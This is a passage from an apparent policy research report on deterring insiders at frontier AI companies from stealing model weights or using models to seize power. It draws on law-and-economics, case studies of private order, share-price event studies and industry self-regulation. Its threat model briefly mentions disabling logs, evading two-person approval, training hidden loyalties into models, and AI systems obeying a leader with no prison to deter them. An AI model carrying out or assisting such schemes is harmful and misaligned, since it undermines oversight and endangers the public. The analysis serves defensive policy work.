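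Much of that prevention would come from insider controls, which the companies run. The state can require and inspect these controls, and it can arrest people before they finish.

### Punishing the attempt

The state can arrest someone early only if the early steps are crimes. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that punishing attempts that cause no harm adds to deterrence by raising the chance that an offender will face a penalty. This is a useful addition to punishing the completed act for most crimes, but it is essential for a seizure of power, because a law that applied only to successful attempts would never punish anyone.

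Suppose that an insider's plan takes five steps, such as disabling a log, getting around the second approver and training a hidden loyalty into a model. If each step has a 20 percent chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered is 67 percent. If only the last step is a crime, the chance that the police will have a case is 20 percent. The company might discover an earlier step and dismiss the insider, but it could not have the insider arrested, and a chief executive could dismiss whoever made the discovery.

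However, imposing the maximum sentence for each early step can give a plotter who has already begun a reason to finish. Consider a plotter who stands to gain $1 billion, with a 5 percent chance of success and the same punishments as in the table. The plan has an expected gain of $50 million and an expected punishment of $190 million, so the plotter stays out. But suppose the plotter has begun anyway, perhaps through overconfidence, and already faces the full punishment for the first step. Stopping now means an expected loss of $200 million, if the state is just as likely to catch a plotter who stops. Going on means an expected loss of only $140 million.

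Economists call the incentive to stop at a lesser offence marginal deterrence, and *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) includes it among the basic topics of the field. A much lighter penalty for plotters who stop and report themselves would restore that incentive here. If the lighter penalty cut the expected punishment to $20 million, stopping would clearly be better than going on.

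Punishment is also more useful against helpers than against leaders. An engineer might be offered $50 million if a plan with a 50 percent chance of success works. The engineer's expected gain would be $25 million, and the expected loss from the same punishments would be $100 million. The engineer should refuse, even if the leader expects to gain so much that no sentence would matter. A state that cannot deter the leader might still prevent the attempt by deterring everyone the leader needs. That would not work in Forethought's scenarios, in which AI systems replace the helpers, because the threat of prison need not deter AI systems that follow a leader's orders.

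Deterrence depends on what people believe their chances are. A chief executive who thinks a plan has a 50 percent chance of success will respond to the threat of punishment on that basis, even if the true chance is 5 percent. Companies and governments can correct some of this overconfidence by letting insiders know that controls exist and that they catch people. This may not persuade someone who is very overconfident, but a two-person lock on the weights will still stop that person from accessing them alone.

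## Historical and field studies of order without law

Fieldwork and archives are needed to show whether people have stayed honest without a state, since a theorem can prove only that it is possible. Researchers have described several groups that seem to have done so, including cattle ranchers, diamond dealers and medieval merchants. Others have since re-examined some of these groups and found that law, or family and religion, played a larger part in keeping order than the first studies reported.

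### Cattle ranchers in Shasta County

In Shasta County, in northern California, a cattle owner's liability for damage to a neighbour's land depends on where the cattle stray. In most of the county, known as open range, the owner usually owes nothing for accidental damage to unfenced land. Where the county's elected board has closed the range, the owner must pay even if nobody was careless. The board had closed areas dozens of times since 1945, so a researcher could see whether people behaved differently when the law changed. Ellickson (1986) conducted 73 interviews for *Of Coase and Cattle*, 28 of them with landowners and the rest with people such as judges, insurance adjusters and county officials. He checked their accounts against court files and aerial photographs. He admits that the sample was small and not random, and that it probably included too many cooperative people.

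The legal changes made no visible difference. In both open and closed range, nearly everyone thought owners should keep their cattle off other people's land. Every landowner had dealt with stray animals, yet in most years nobody in the county sued over them. Landowners normally phoned the animal's owner, who apologised and fetched it. If it was easier to wait for the next round-up, a rancher would feed a neighbour's cow for weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and not ask for the money. Neighbours kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. Because they also shared water, fences and a volunteer fire department, they had many chances to settle what they owed.

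Neighbours first gossiped about people who kept letting their cattle stray. This usually worked, because many families had lived in Shasta County for generations and planned to stay. If it failed, victims might drive the animals somewhere inconvenient or threaten to kill them. Six landowners told Ellickson that they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had shot cattle. Killing a neighbour's livestock is a crime in California, so Shasta's informal order depended partly on illegal acts.

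Gossip had no effect on Frank Ellis, Ellickson's pseudonym for a rancher who let a large herd roam. Neighbours complained to the Cattlemen's Association, thinking he might at least care what other ranchers thought, but he didn't. One neighbour, who had seized three of the cattle and fed them for three months, eventually sued him for $750. Ellis sued back for $11,500, and the case ended when his insurer paid $400. The county had more leverage. A board member told Ellis he would support closing the range unless Ellis built three miles of fence. *Beastly Neighbors*, by the anthropologist Yngvesson, reports that Ellis fenced part of his land only after county officials became involved.

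Informal order worked on the neighbours, who cared about their reputations. Ellis did not care about his, and it took public officials to change his behaviour. An insider about to gain decisive power would be much more like Ellis than like his neighbours.

In *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's 1991 book *Order Without Law*, Yngvesson argues that Ellickson separated neighbourliness from law too sharply. He treats Ellis as a deviant, but she thinks that fights like the one involving Ellis, with their petitions and appeals to officials, helped produce the county's order. She also points out that the neighbours were far from equal, because established ranchers had ties to officials that newcomers lacked. Her explanation for the lack of lawsuits is more mundane than Ellickson's. Courts tend to dismiss quarrels between neighbours, and suing often costs more than the damage. The historian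 Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, also calls Ellickson's model flawed and notes that it assumes people are rational actors.

Ellickson does not claim that neighbours can do without a state altogether. Yngvesson reports that, according to his book, a close-knit group always has basic rights that come from outside rules, such as those against murder and enslavement.

### Diamond dealers

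Diamonds are a hard test for private order because a buyer can easily carry off a fortune and disappear. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which had 2,000 members. They closed deals with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche", and few broke their word, even though buyers often took the stones away and paid 30 or 60 days later.

Members must take their disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators. They submitted about 150 disputes a year and settled roughly 85 percent of them in compulsory conciliation. The club keeps a dispute secret if the loser pays promptly. If the loser has not paid after ten working days, the club posts the dealer's photograph in its rooms and notifies the other diamond exchanges, of which there were twenty worldwide. It can also suspend or expel the dealer. About 80 percent of the rough diamonds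 entering the United States passed through members' hands, so exclusion could ruin a business. The club's practice of publicizing only unpaid judgments is close to that of the private judge in the model by Milgrom and colleagues, who records only unpaid judgments.

Bernstein treats the future profit a dealer would lose by cheating as a bond. Some stones could be worth more than the bond, and she notes that sellers usually auction the largest ones in public, partly to reduce the risk of cheating. The trade relies on reputation for ordinary stones and uses other safeguards for those that might be worth stealing. Two-person approval is a similar safeguard for model weights.

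The club also has trouble using expulsion, its harshest penalty. It prefers suspension, because an expelled dealer has nothing left to lose and may sue. One expelled member did sue, and federal competition officials investigated the club. By the time Bernstein wrote, the club would not expel anyone until a court had confirmed the arbitrators' decision.

Reputation does not explain why a dealer stays honest in the last year before retirement. Barak Richman, a legal scholar who also studied the New York diamond trade, thinks family and religion solve this last-round problem. Established dealers pass their businesses and good names to their children, so a father who cheats at the end of his career damages what his sons inherit. Many of the brokers and cutters have no valuable business to pass on, but they belong to ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities and could lose their standing there. Bernstein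 had noted that the arbitrators could bring a defiant Orthodox dealer before a rabbinical court that could ban him from the community. But she thought religious ties were weakening and that fast information about reputations could largely replace them.

If Bernstein is right that information is enough, the AI industry could build a good register of offenders and expect it to work. If Richman is right that the diamond trade depends on inheritance and faith, its system will be very hard to copy, because few AI engineers expect to leave their jobs to their children. Many of them share friends and professional circles in San Francisco, but those are much weaker ties. The later history of the trade seems to favour Richman. A review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, says that something close to commerce without law has existed in diamonds for much of a millennium, but Richman's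 *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017) describes how trust among the dealers had broken down.

### Cotton merchants

The American cotton trade has had its own rules and arbitrators since the mid-1800s. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001) draws on decades of arbitration records, along with interviews and surveys of merchants and textile mills. The Memphis Cotton Exchange's tribunal took 39 days on average to decide a case between 1978 and 1991. Winners could ask a court to enforce an award but rarely needed to, because a merchant who refused to pay risked a widely publicised expulsion.

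Merchants and mills often accepted late deliveries and extended deadlines, and went to arbitration only when they thought the other side was acting in bad faith. They also tended to sign several overlapping contracts instead of one long one, so a merchant who cheated on a February delivery would have an angry partner for the March and April deliveries.

The disputes that reached arbitration show when this cooperation broke down. Another tribunal, the Board of Appeals, heard 28 cases between merchants and mills from 1975 to 1996. Bernstein found that in 54 percent of them the parties clearly did not intend to deal with each other again, usually because one of them was in financial trouble, had closed an office or had changed owners, or because the person who handled the deal had retired. A further 18 percent concerned a government subsidy programme under which so much money depended on who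 possessed the cotton on a particular day that one side was willing to end the relationship.

The merchants' associations partly solved the problem of bankruptcy. In practice, a bankrupt merchant who wanted to return to the trade had to repay other members in full, even if a court had cancelled the debts. The threat of exclusion could therefore make people pay more than everything they owned, which a fine cannot do. But Bernstein concedes that the threat fails against someone who has done too much wrong to be let back in, because that person has no money or reputation left to lose and so no reason to repay.

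The Memphis exchange also required each member to buy a membership, which served as a contractual hostage because the exchange could auction it to pay an unpaid award. Memberships were once worth about $20,000, but by 1997 the price had fallen to about $2,500. A hostage protects the other side only while it keeps its value, and an AI company's shares, if used as a hostage, could also fall sharply.

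### The Maghribi traders and the law merchant

The most disputed case is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily have kept the proceeds. In articles published in 1989 and 1993, the economist Avner Greif used letters preserved in a Cairo synagogue to argue that the traders had formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, passed on news by letter and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member until he made amends. In Greif's best-known example, from around 1055, traders as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with an agent in Jerusalem who they believed had embezzled a merchant's money. They dealt with him again after he compensated the victim.

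Greif also explained why merchants who had lost nothing would join a boycott. A known cheat expects little work from other merchants, so he has less to lose by cheating again. A merchant would have to pay him extra to keep him honest, which makes it cheaper to hire someone with a clean record. This answers Dixit's worry that people gain by dealing with a cheat whom they are supposed to shun. But this reasoning depends on agents being about equally useful, and an AI company may be willing to pay extra for a brilliant researcher with a bad record.

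Edwards and Ogilvie challenged the whole account in 2012. They reread the letters and concluded that the Maghribis used courts and other legal means to enforce agreements, worked with people outside the group and did not punish cheats collectively in the way Greif described. Greif replied in the same year that many of their legal examples had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and that merchants seldom took agents to court. If he is right about how rarely merchants sued, reputation usually kept agents honest. Even so, rare lawsuits do not prove that courts were unimportant, because an agent who knows that his employer could sue may behave well enough to avoid a lawsuit.

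The legal historian Emily Kadens, in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), argues that medieval merchants across Europe did not share a uniform customary commercial law, the so-called law merchant, that they had created and enforced themselves. She argues that practices differed from place to place, and that the rules that did spread widely were mostly contract forms and legislation. Her argument weakens a favourite precedent for the idea that an industry will produce its own binding law if the state does not intervene.

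### Shared pastures, and the problem of survivors

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that share a resource such as grazing land, fish or irrigation water. In Törbel, a Swiss village, nobody could send more cows to the common meadow than they could feed through the winter, and the official who caught offenders kept half of each fine. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom proposed eight design principles that long-lived arrangements tend to follow:

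- The community defines who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government allows them to organise.
- In larger systems, small groups handle local matters within bigger ones.

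Small first penalties make sense for a villager who grazes one extra cow, which does little damage and may be a mistake. They would be useless against an insider who needs only one offence to do serious damage, though a company can still use them for minor breaches of its access rules. The principle about government also matters, because even these communities needed a state that would respect their rules.

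Ostrom compared lasting arrangements with fragile and failed ones, such as fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka, but few researchers on private order have made similar comparisons. *Norms & Law* (2012) notes that research on private legal systems consists mainly of case studies of industry groups. *What's So Private about Private Ordering?* (2011) observes that most work on private orders draws its conditions for success from the one group it describes.

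Field studies tend to cover systems that lasted, which makes success look easier than it is. Suppose that 100 trades set up private enforcement and it lasts in only ten. A researcher visits those ten, finds that all are small and stable, and concludes that small, stable groups can police themselves. But if 60 of the 90 failures were also small and stable, only 10 of the 70 small, stable groups succeeded, or 14 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because failed systems leave few records and few researchers study them.

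Case studies are much better at showing how a system works and where it strains than how often it succeeds. They also don't show that a good norm will appear when a group needs one. The economist Caplan (1992), who admired Ellickson's book, thought its only weakness was that it lacked a theory of how efficient norms displace inefficient ones. Finally, none of these groups had a member who might soon overpower all the others.

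### How AI companies compare

Although the cases are disputed, some conditions recur across them. The table compares AI companies with the groups that have managed to police themselves.

| Condition | Groups that policed themselves | Frontier AI companies | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small, stable group | Ranching families who stayed for generations | A few leading companies, but thousands of insiders who change jobs | For companies, not for insiders |
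| Repeated dealings | Overlapping cotton contracts | Long relationships with large customers and suppliers, but often short ones with staff | Partly |
| Cheap information about breaches | A phone call about a stray cow | Evidence mostly in the company's own logs | No |
| A costly exit | Loss of access to most of the diamond trade | Rivals and investors eager to hire or fund people who leave | Rarely |
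| Modest stakes per breach | $10 to $100 of cattle feed | A stolen or altered model that could be worth billions | Not for the gravest breaches |
| Harm that falls on members | A neighbour's hay or a merchant's unpaid bill | Harm that could fall on the public | Only for some breaches |

The small number of companies is the most encouraging fact for private enforcement. Even counting the handful in the United States and China that are trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, there are far fewer than the ninety member firms of the Memphis Cotton Exchange.

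The AI companies' employees are much less settled. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. It also found that OpenAI kept about 67 percent of its recruits for two years and Anthropic about 80 percent. California, where most of these people work, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. These moves help gossip spread, since people who have worked at two companies know colleagues at both. But they also mean that losing one job does a skilled engineer little harm, unless other companies learn the reason and care about it.

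Leaders may find exit even easier because, unlike an expelled diamond dealer, they may be able to take other members with them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, Microsoft had offered him a job and nearly all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to follow him. He was back in charge within five days. An outside review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, so the case does not show a cheat escaping punishment. But a board that dismissed a leader for a real breach of insider controls could face the same response.

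News of breaches also spreads slowly. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an outside hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the police. The company said that no customer data had been taken, but the theft was serious, and customers and rivals did not learn of it for more than a year. They might never have learned of a theft by an insider, since a company has even more reason to hide a failure of its own staff.

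The largest difference between these cases and frontier AI companies is the stakes. Shasta neighbours could let small losses balance out over the years because no single cow did enough damage to threaten the relationship. A frontier model is worth far more than the subsidy that cotton merchants fell out over.

The ranchers seldom sued each other, but Yngvesson recounts that two ranching brothers filed numerous small claims against motorists who had hit and killed their cattle. Neighbours forgave each other partly because each expected to be the offender some day, whereas a passing motorist would never have the chance to return the favour. Like those motorists, most people whom a misused AI model might harm have no continuing relationship with the company and no favour to withhold.

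A private system can serve its members at the expense of everyone else. Bernstein notes that the cotton tribunal's published opinions sometimes revealed that a firm was close to failure, but omitted firms' names. Other cotton traders learned through gossip which firm it was and could protect themselves, while railways, truckers and insurers took longer to find out. An AI industry body might similarly share news of a dangerous breach among its members and keep it from the public.

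Private order is therefore most promising where the companies are the victims, as when an employee steals model weights. Rivals would also rather not hire a thief, although competition law limits how far they can agree on a joint blacklist. If a chief executive misuses the company's models to gain power, the company may not be a victim. Its employees and shareholders might even profit, while the people harmed would have no group from which to expel the executive.

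## Market studies of how much a bad reputation costs a company

Economists have used falls in share prices since the 1980s to estimate what a bad reputation costs a company, whereas nobody adds up what a cheat loses when ranchers or diamond dealers shun him. A share price depends on what investors think the company's future profits are worth, so if a scandal will drive customers away, the price should fall as soon as investors hear about it.

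### How an event study works

An event study compares a share price with the path it would probably have taken without the news. If a share returns R on a given day and the whole market returns M, the abnormal return is

AR = R − (α + β × M).

Here β (beta) is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α (alpha) is the daily return it usually earns apart from the market. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, estimated both from about 260 trading days before each announcement. They then added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after, and subtracted what the company had to pay:

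reputational loss = abnormal fall in market value − fines − compensation.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion admits to misconduct, and its shares fall 4 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the shares should have risen 1.2 percent, so the abnormal fall is 5.2 percent, or $5.2 billion. If fines and compensation come to $700 million, the remaining $4.5 billion is the reputational loss. This is the profit investors expect the company to lose because customers buy less or lenders and suppliers demand better terms. It also includes the effect of anything else investors learned at the same time, so the method works best when the news comes as a surprise.

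### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Karpoff and Lott (1993), in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, found that damage to reputation accounted for nearly all of what companies lost by committing fraud. The companies lost an average of $60.8 million in share value, and legal costs explained only 5.5 percent of that, according to a summary by the University of Washington, Karpoff's employer.

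*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), a much larger study, examined all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation that US federal authorities brought from 1978 to 2002. Companies lost 38 percent of their market value on average. About a quarter of this loss was a correction, since the false accounts had inflated the price. Expected legal penalties made up another 9 percent, and the remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Companies that relied more on unwritten promises lost more, which fits Klein and Leffler's theory. The same probably applies to AI companies, whose customers have to trust them with data and with models nobody can fully inspect.

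Courts did not impose most of these heavy penalties. But federal authorities acted in all 585 cases, so the study cannot show how much a bad reputation would have cost the companies without government action. Companies often revealed the problem themselves by disclosing an accounting irregularity, but US law already requires listed companies to publish audited accounts. No comparable law requires AI companies to publish their access logs.

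Studies of pollution cases, by contrast, have found no significant reputational penalty. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost about as much as the law made them pay, and that larger legal penalties went with larger losses. A summary by the asset manager Mirova puts the average fall in share value at only 0.62 percent, with a reputational part too small to distinguish from zero. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer cases and reached the same conclusion.

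Fraud and pollution differ in many ways, so the British study by Armour and colleagues is a better test of whether the victim's identity matters. From 2001 to 2011, British financial regulators normally announced a case only once, after finishing the investigation and setting the fine. Shareholders there rarely sue, so investors learned the full legal cost at once. The researchers kept 40 of 341 cases, removing those that involved unlisted companies, leaks or other confusing news. In 26 cases the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14 it had harmed outsiders, for example by neglecting rules against money laundering.

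The companies that harmed customers or investors suffered a reputational loss of 2.31 percent of their market value. Those that harmed outsiders suffered no measurable reputational loss, although their fines were larger on average as a share of their value.

Fourteen cases are too few to prove that the loss was zero, and the study's margin of error allows for a loss of almost 2 percent. But the pollution studies also suggest little or no reputational loss. The explanation is that customers have good reason to leave a bank that cheats them, but can expect the same service as before from one that has only helped a stranger launder money. Wehrly concludes in *CEJS Fellowship Summary* that legal penalties matter more where reputational penalties are small.

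Studies of data breaches find a similar pattern. In 2003, Katherine Campbell and three co-authors found that share prices fell significantly after breaches that exposed confidential data, but not after other breaches. In 2021, Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues reported that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of an attack when hackers took customers' financial information, but had no significant loss when hackers took none. Stealing only a model's weights would not expose customer data.

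### Which kind of harm an insider would do

An insider's misuse of AI could fall into either category. The table applies the pattern from the studies to five cases that none of the studies covered.

| What the insider does | Who suffers first | Likely reputational loss if it comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sells customers' confidential data | Customers | Large |
| Secretly alters the model that customers use | Customers | Large |
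| Sells the weights to a foreign government | Investors, and later perhaps the public | Moderate, depending on whether customers fear for their own data |
| Uses internal models to hack or manipulate outsiders | Outsiders | Small |
| Uses internal models to try to seize power | Everyone | Unknown |

The weights are worth a great deal, so the share price would probably fall sharply after a theft. Most of that fall would reflect the loss of the secret rather than damage to the company's reputation. The theft might still hurt its reputation with customers. For example, a bank that learns an engineer stole the weights may well ask whether its own data is any safer.

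Unlike money laundering, an attempt to seize power would also threaten the company's customers, so they might leave even though it had served them well. Nobody has data on a harm of that size. If the attempt succeeded, customers would leave too late to matter.

Even when a company's reputational loss is large, the insider may lose little. A loss of 2.31 percent would cost a company worth $1.5 trillion about $35 billion, enough to make its board take insider controls seriously. (The loss could well be smaller, since Armour and colleagues found that bigger companies lost a smaller share of their value.) But an engineer with $20 million in the company's shares would lose only $462,000, less than a tenth of the $5 million that the thief in an earlier example offered for the weights. Dismissal probably matters more. In a companion paper on the individuals whom US authorities held responsible for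 false accounts, Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that 93 percent lost their jobs.

### The disputes of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic's critics accused it of going back on its safety promises, and some employees of AI companies resigned in public. These disputes are the closest thing to a test of whether an AI company loses business when its reputation for safety suffers, though none of them was about an insider stealing or misusing a model.

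In February, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more capable models to safeguards. It dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic took a similar position in its later prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This position has some merit, given the race pressure described earlier.

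Any loss of customers was too small to show up in Anthropic's accounts. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, largely because of its early focus on business customers. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, but the company attributed the slowdown to price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million. Sales might have grown faster if Anthropic had kept the commitments, but a boycott large enough to change the company's mind would be hard to miss in these figures.

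This is what we would expect from the event studies, because a promise to pause mainly protects the public. It doesn't show that customers would tolerate whatever a company does, since many of them may have agreed with the decision or never heard of it.

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, and his resignation was reported around the world. According to The State of AI, Coxon had joined earlier in the year because of the company's reputation for safety, and described its safety work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors keep moving. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

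No public figures show whether either company now finds it harder to hire. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees. But Coxon's reason for joining suggests that a reputation for safety attracts staff, so the company could lose some of them if it lost that reputation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. If such people leave or refuse to work there, the company loses the employees most likely to object when a leader asks for unmonitored access. This sanction could therefore weaken insider controls.

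On November 18, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the signers include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with people who want AI built as fast as possible. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants AI companies to compete on safety and wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially. The spokesperson said the company remains true to that vision.

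Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. The offering raised a record $93.5 billion, and small investors put in about $772 million on the first day (The News International, 2026, *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check*). The shares closed that day 17 percent above the $83 offer price. They fell 8.5 percent the next day and had slipped below $83 by November 24 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*).

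There is little reason to blame the statement for the shares' fall of about 15 percent in three trading days. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) describes a broad retreat from AI shares on the second day, and one investor quoted by Dina thought the offering had been overpriced. An event study could not show whether the statement caused the fall, because the shares had no trading history from which to estimate α and β, and investors knew about the statement before the first trade.

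A falling share price would also put limited pressure on Anthropic's leaders. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, run by people with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Outside shareholders who lose confidence in the founders can sell their shares but cannot vote the founders out. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering, according to Dina, and a later scandal would not reduce what they received for it.

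### What share prices miss

Anthropic had no daily share price in February or September, so nobody can run an event study on the dropped commitments or on Coxon's resignation. Private companies get a new valuation only when they raise money, often months apart, and by then much else has changed. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, Alphabet, but Alphabet's share price also responds to news about search and advertising, which would make the effect of news about DeepMind's insiders hard to isolate. Now that Anthropic is public, researchers will at least be able to measure how investors react to any future scandal there.

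They will still see only scandals that come out. Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimate that for each dollar by which false accounts inflated a company's value, exposure cost the company that dollar and another $3.08. If only one fraud in ten came to light, the expected extra cost would be 31 cents. The true detection rate is unknown. The researchers note that the authorities brought about 40 cases for every 100 companies that corrected their accounts, which suggests that the risk of getting caught is not negligible. But a company that corrects its accounts has already found or admitted the problem, so the comparison is weak evidence about frauds that stay hidden.

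Hidden breaches are probably a larger problem at AI companies. False accounts tend to be discovered eventually because the cash isn't there, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, and a secretly altered model may work normally for years. Outsiders may therefore depend on employees to speak up, which companies can discourage. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements that put departing employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company. A chief executive who expects a breach to stay secret has no reason to fear a reputational loss, however severely investors and customers would react if they knew.

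## Studies of industries that police themselves

Customers and investors can punish only the breaches they hear about. An industry body could look for the rest, because its members can show it records they would never show a customer. Companies have a reason to set one up, since a scandal at one company often hurts the whole industry. But each member would like the others to do the expensive work, and the body may be unable to make them do it. The American chemical and nuclear power industries have both tried to solve this problem, with very different results.

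### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. The industry's favourable rating in American polls fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Its main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

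The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. It required "ongoing reduction" of waste, but each company chose its own target, so a plan to use less office paper could have qualified. Companies graded themselves every year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the programme, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

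King and Lenox could run the test because American law makes most large plants report their toxic emissions, including plants outside the association. They used reports from 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent. Then they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same business.

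The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than similar companies. They then improved more slowly than non-members, but this gap was not statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company. The safest conclusion is that members did no better than non-members. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. Some members may have used it to avoid criticism without changing their practices, since observers could not easily tell which members had changed and which had only signed up.

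The main objection to this study is that companies chose whether to join. If the companies whose pollution was hardest to reduce joined to get help, their slow progress might reflect the problems they started with. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It uses conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, but would not directly change how much its plant in Louisiana pollutes. If the Louisiana plant then became cleaner than similar plants elsewhere, membership would probably be the cause.

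According to an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the programme apparently did not reduce members' pollution on average relative to comparable plants outside it. In a few of the draft's calculations, members' air pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to those plants.

The same two researchers found that membership did reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates the reduction at 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent, using one method, but only 0.66 per 100 plants using another, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while the neighbours breathe most of the emissions. Companies would therefore already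 want to prevent accidents and could make good use of advice from their peers.

If that explanation is right, an AI industry body without penalties would probably do more to prevent the theft of model weights than to stop a chief executive from using the models against outsiders.

### What compulsory certification changed

King and Lenox thought Responsible Care needed penalties from "informed outsiders", independent parties able to find out how each company was really doing. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited their research with a direct role in improving the programme. From 2005, members had to hire accredited outside auditors to examine their headquarters and plants. They had to finish the first round of audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

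*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after certification became compulsory. Emissions were already falling across the industry, so the study tested whether members' emissions fell faster relative to other plants' after the change. It found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect either.

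These studies can't rule out a small benefit, but they are evidence against expecting outside audits to fix a weak programme. The certification requirements may explain the result. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft of the emissions study, a company had to have a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. Certification also had less left to improve, because laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988.

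An AI company could similarly get a certificate for its system of reviewing access logs while its chief executive used an unlogged account.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends its own experts and experts from other power companies to inspect every American reactor about every two years. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that about 13,000 experts had taken part by the time it was published, and that chief executives personally receive the results, which are sometimes painful.

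INPO rates nuclear plants and shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives, but not to the public. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the executives meet several times a year and must attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those whose plants perform poorly have to answer for the results. The chairman of one large utility told the journal that he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant, but knew less about two of his coal-fired units. Insurance adds to the pressure. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO, as utilities provide much of the insurance for one another.

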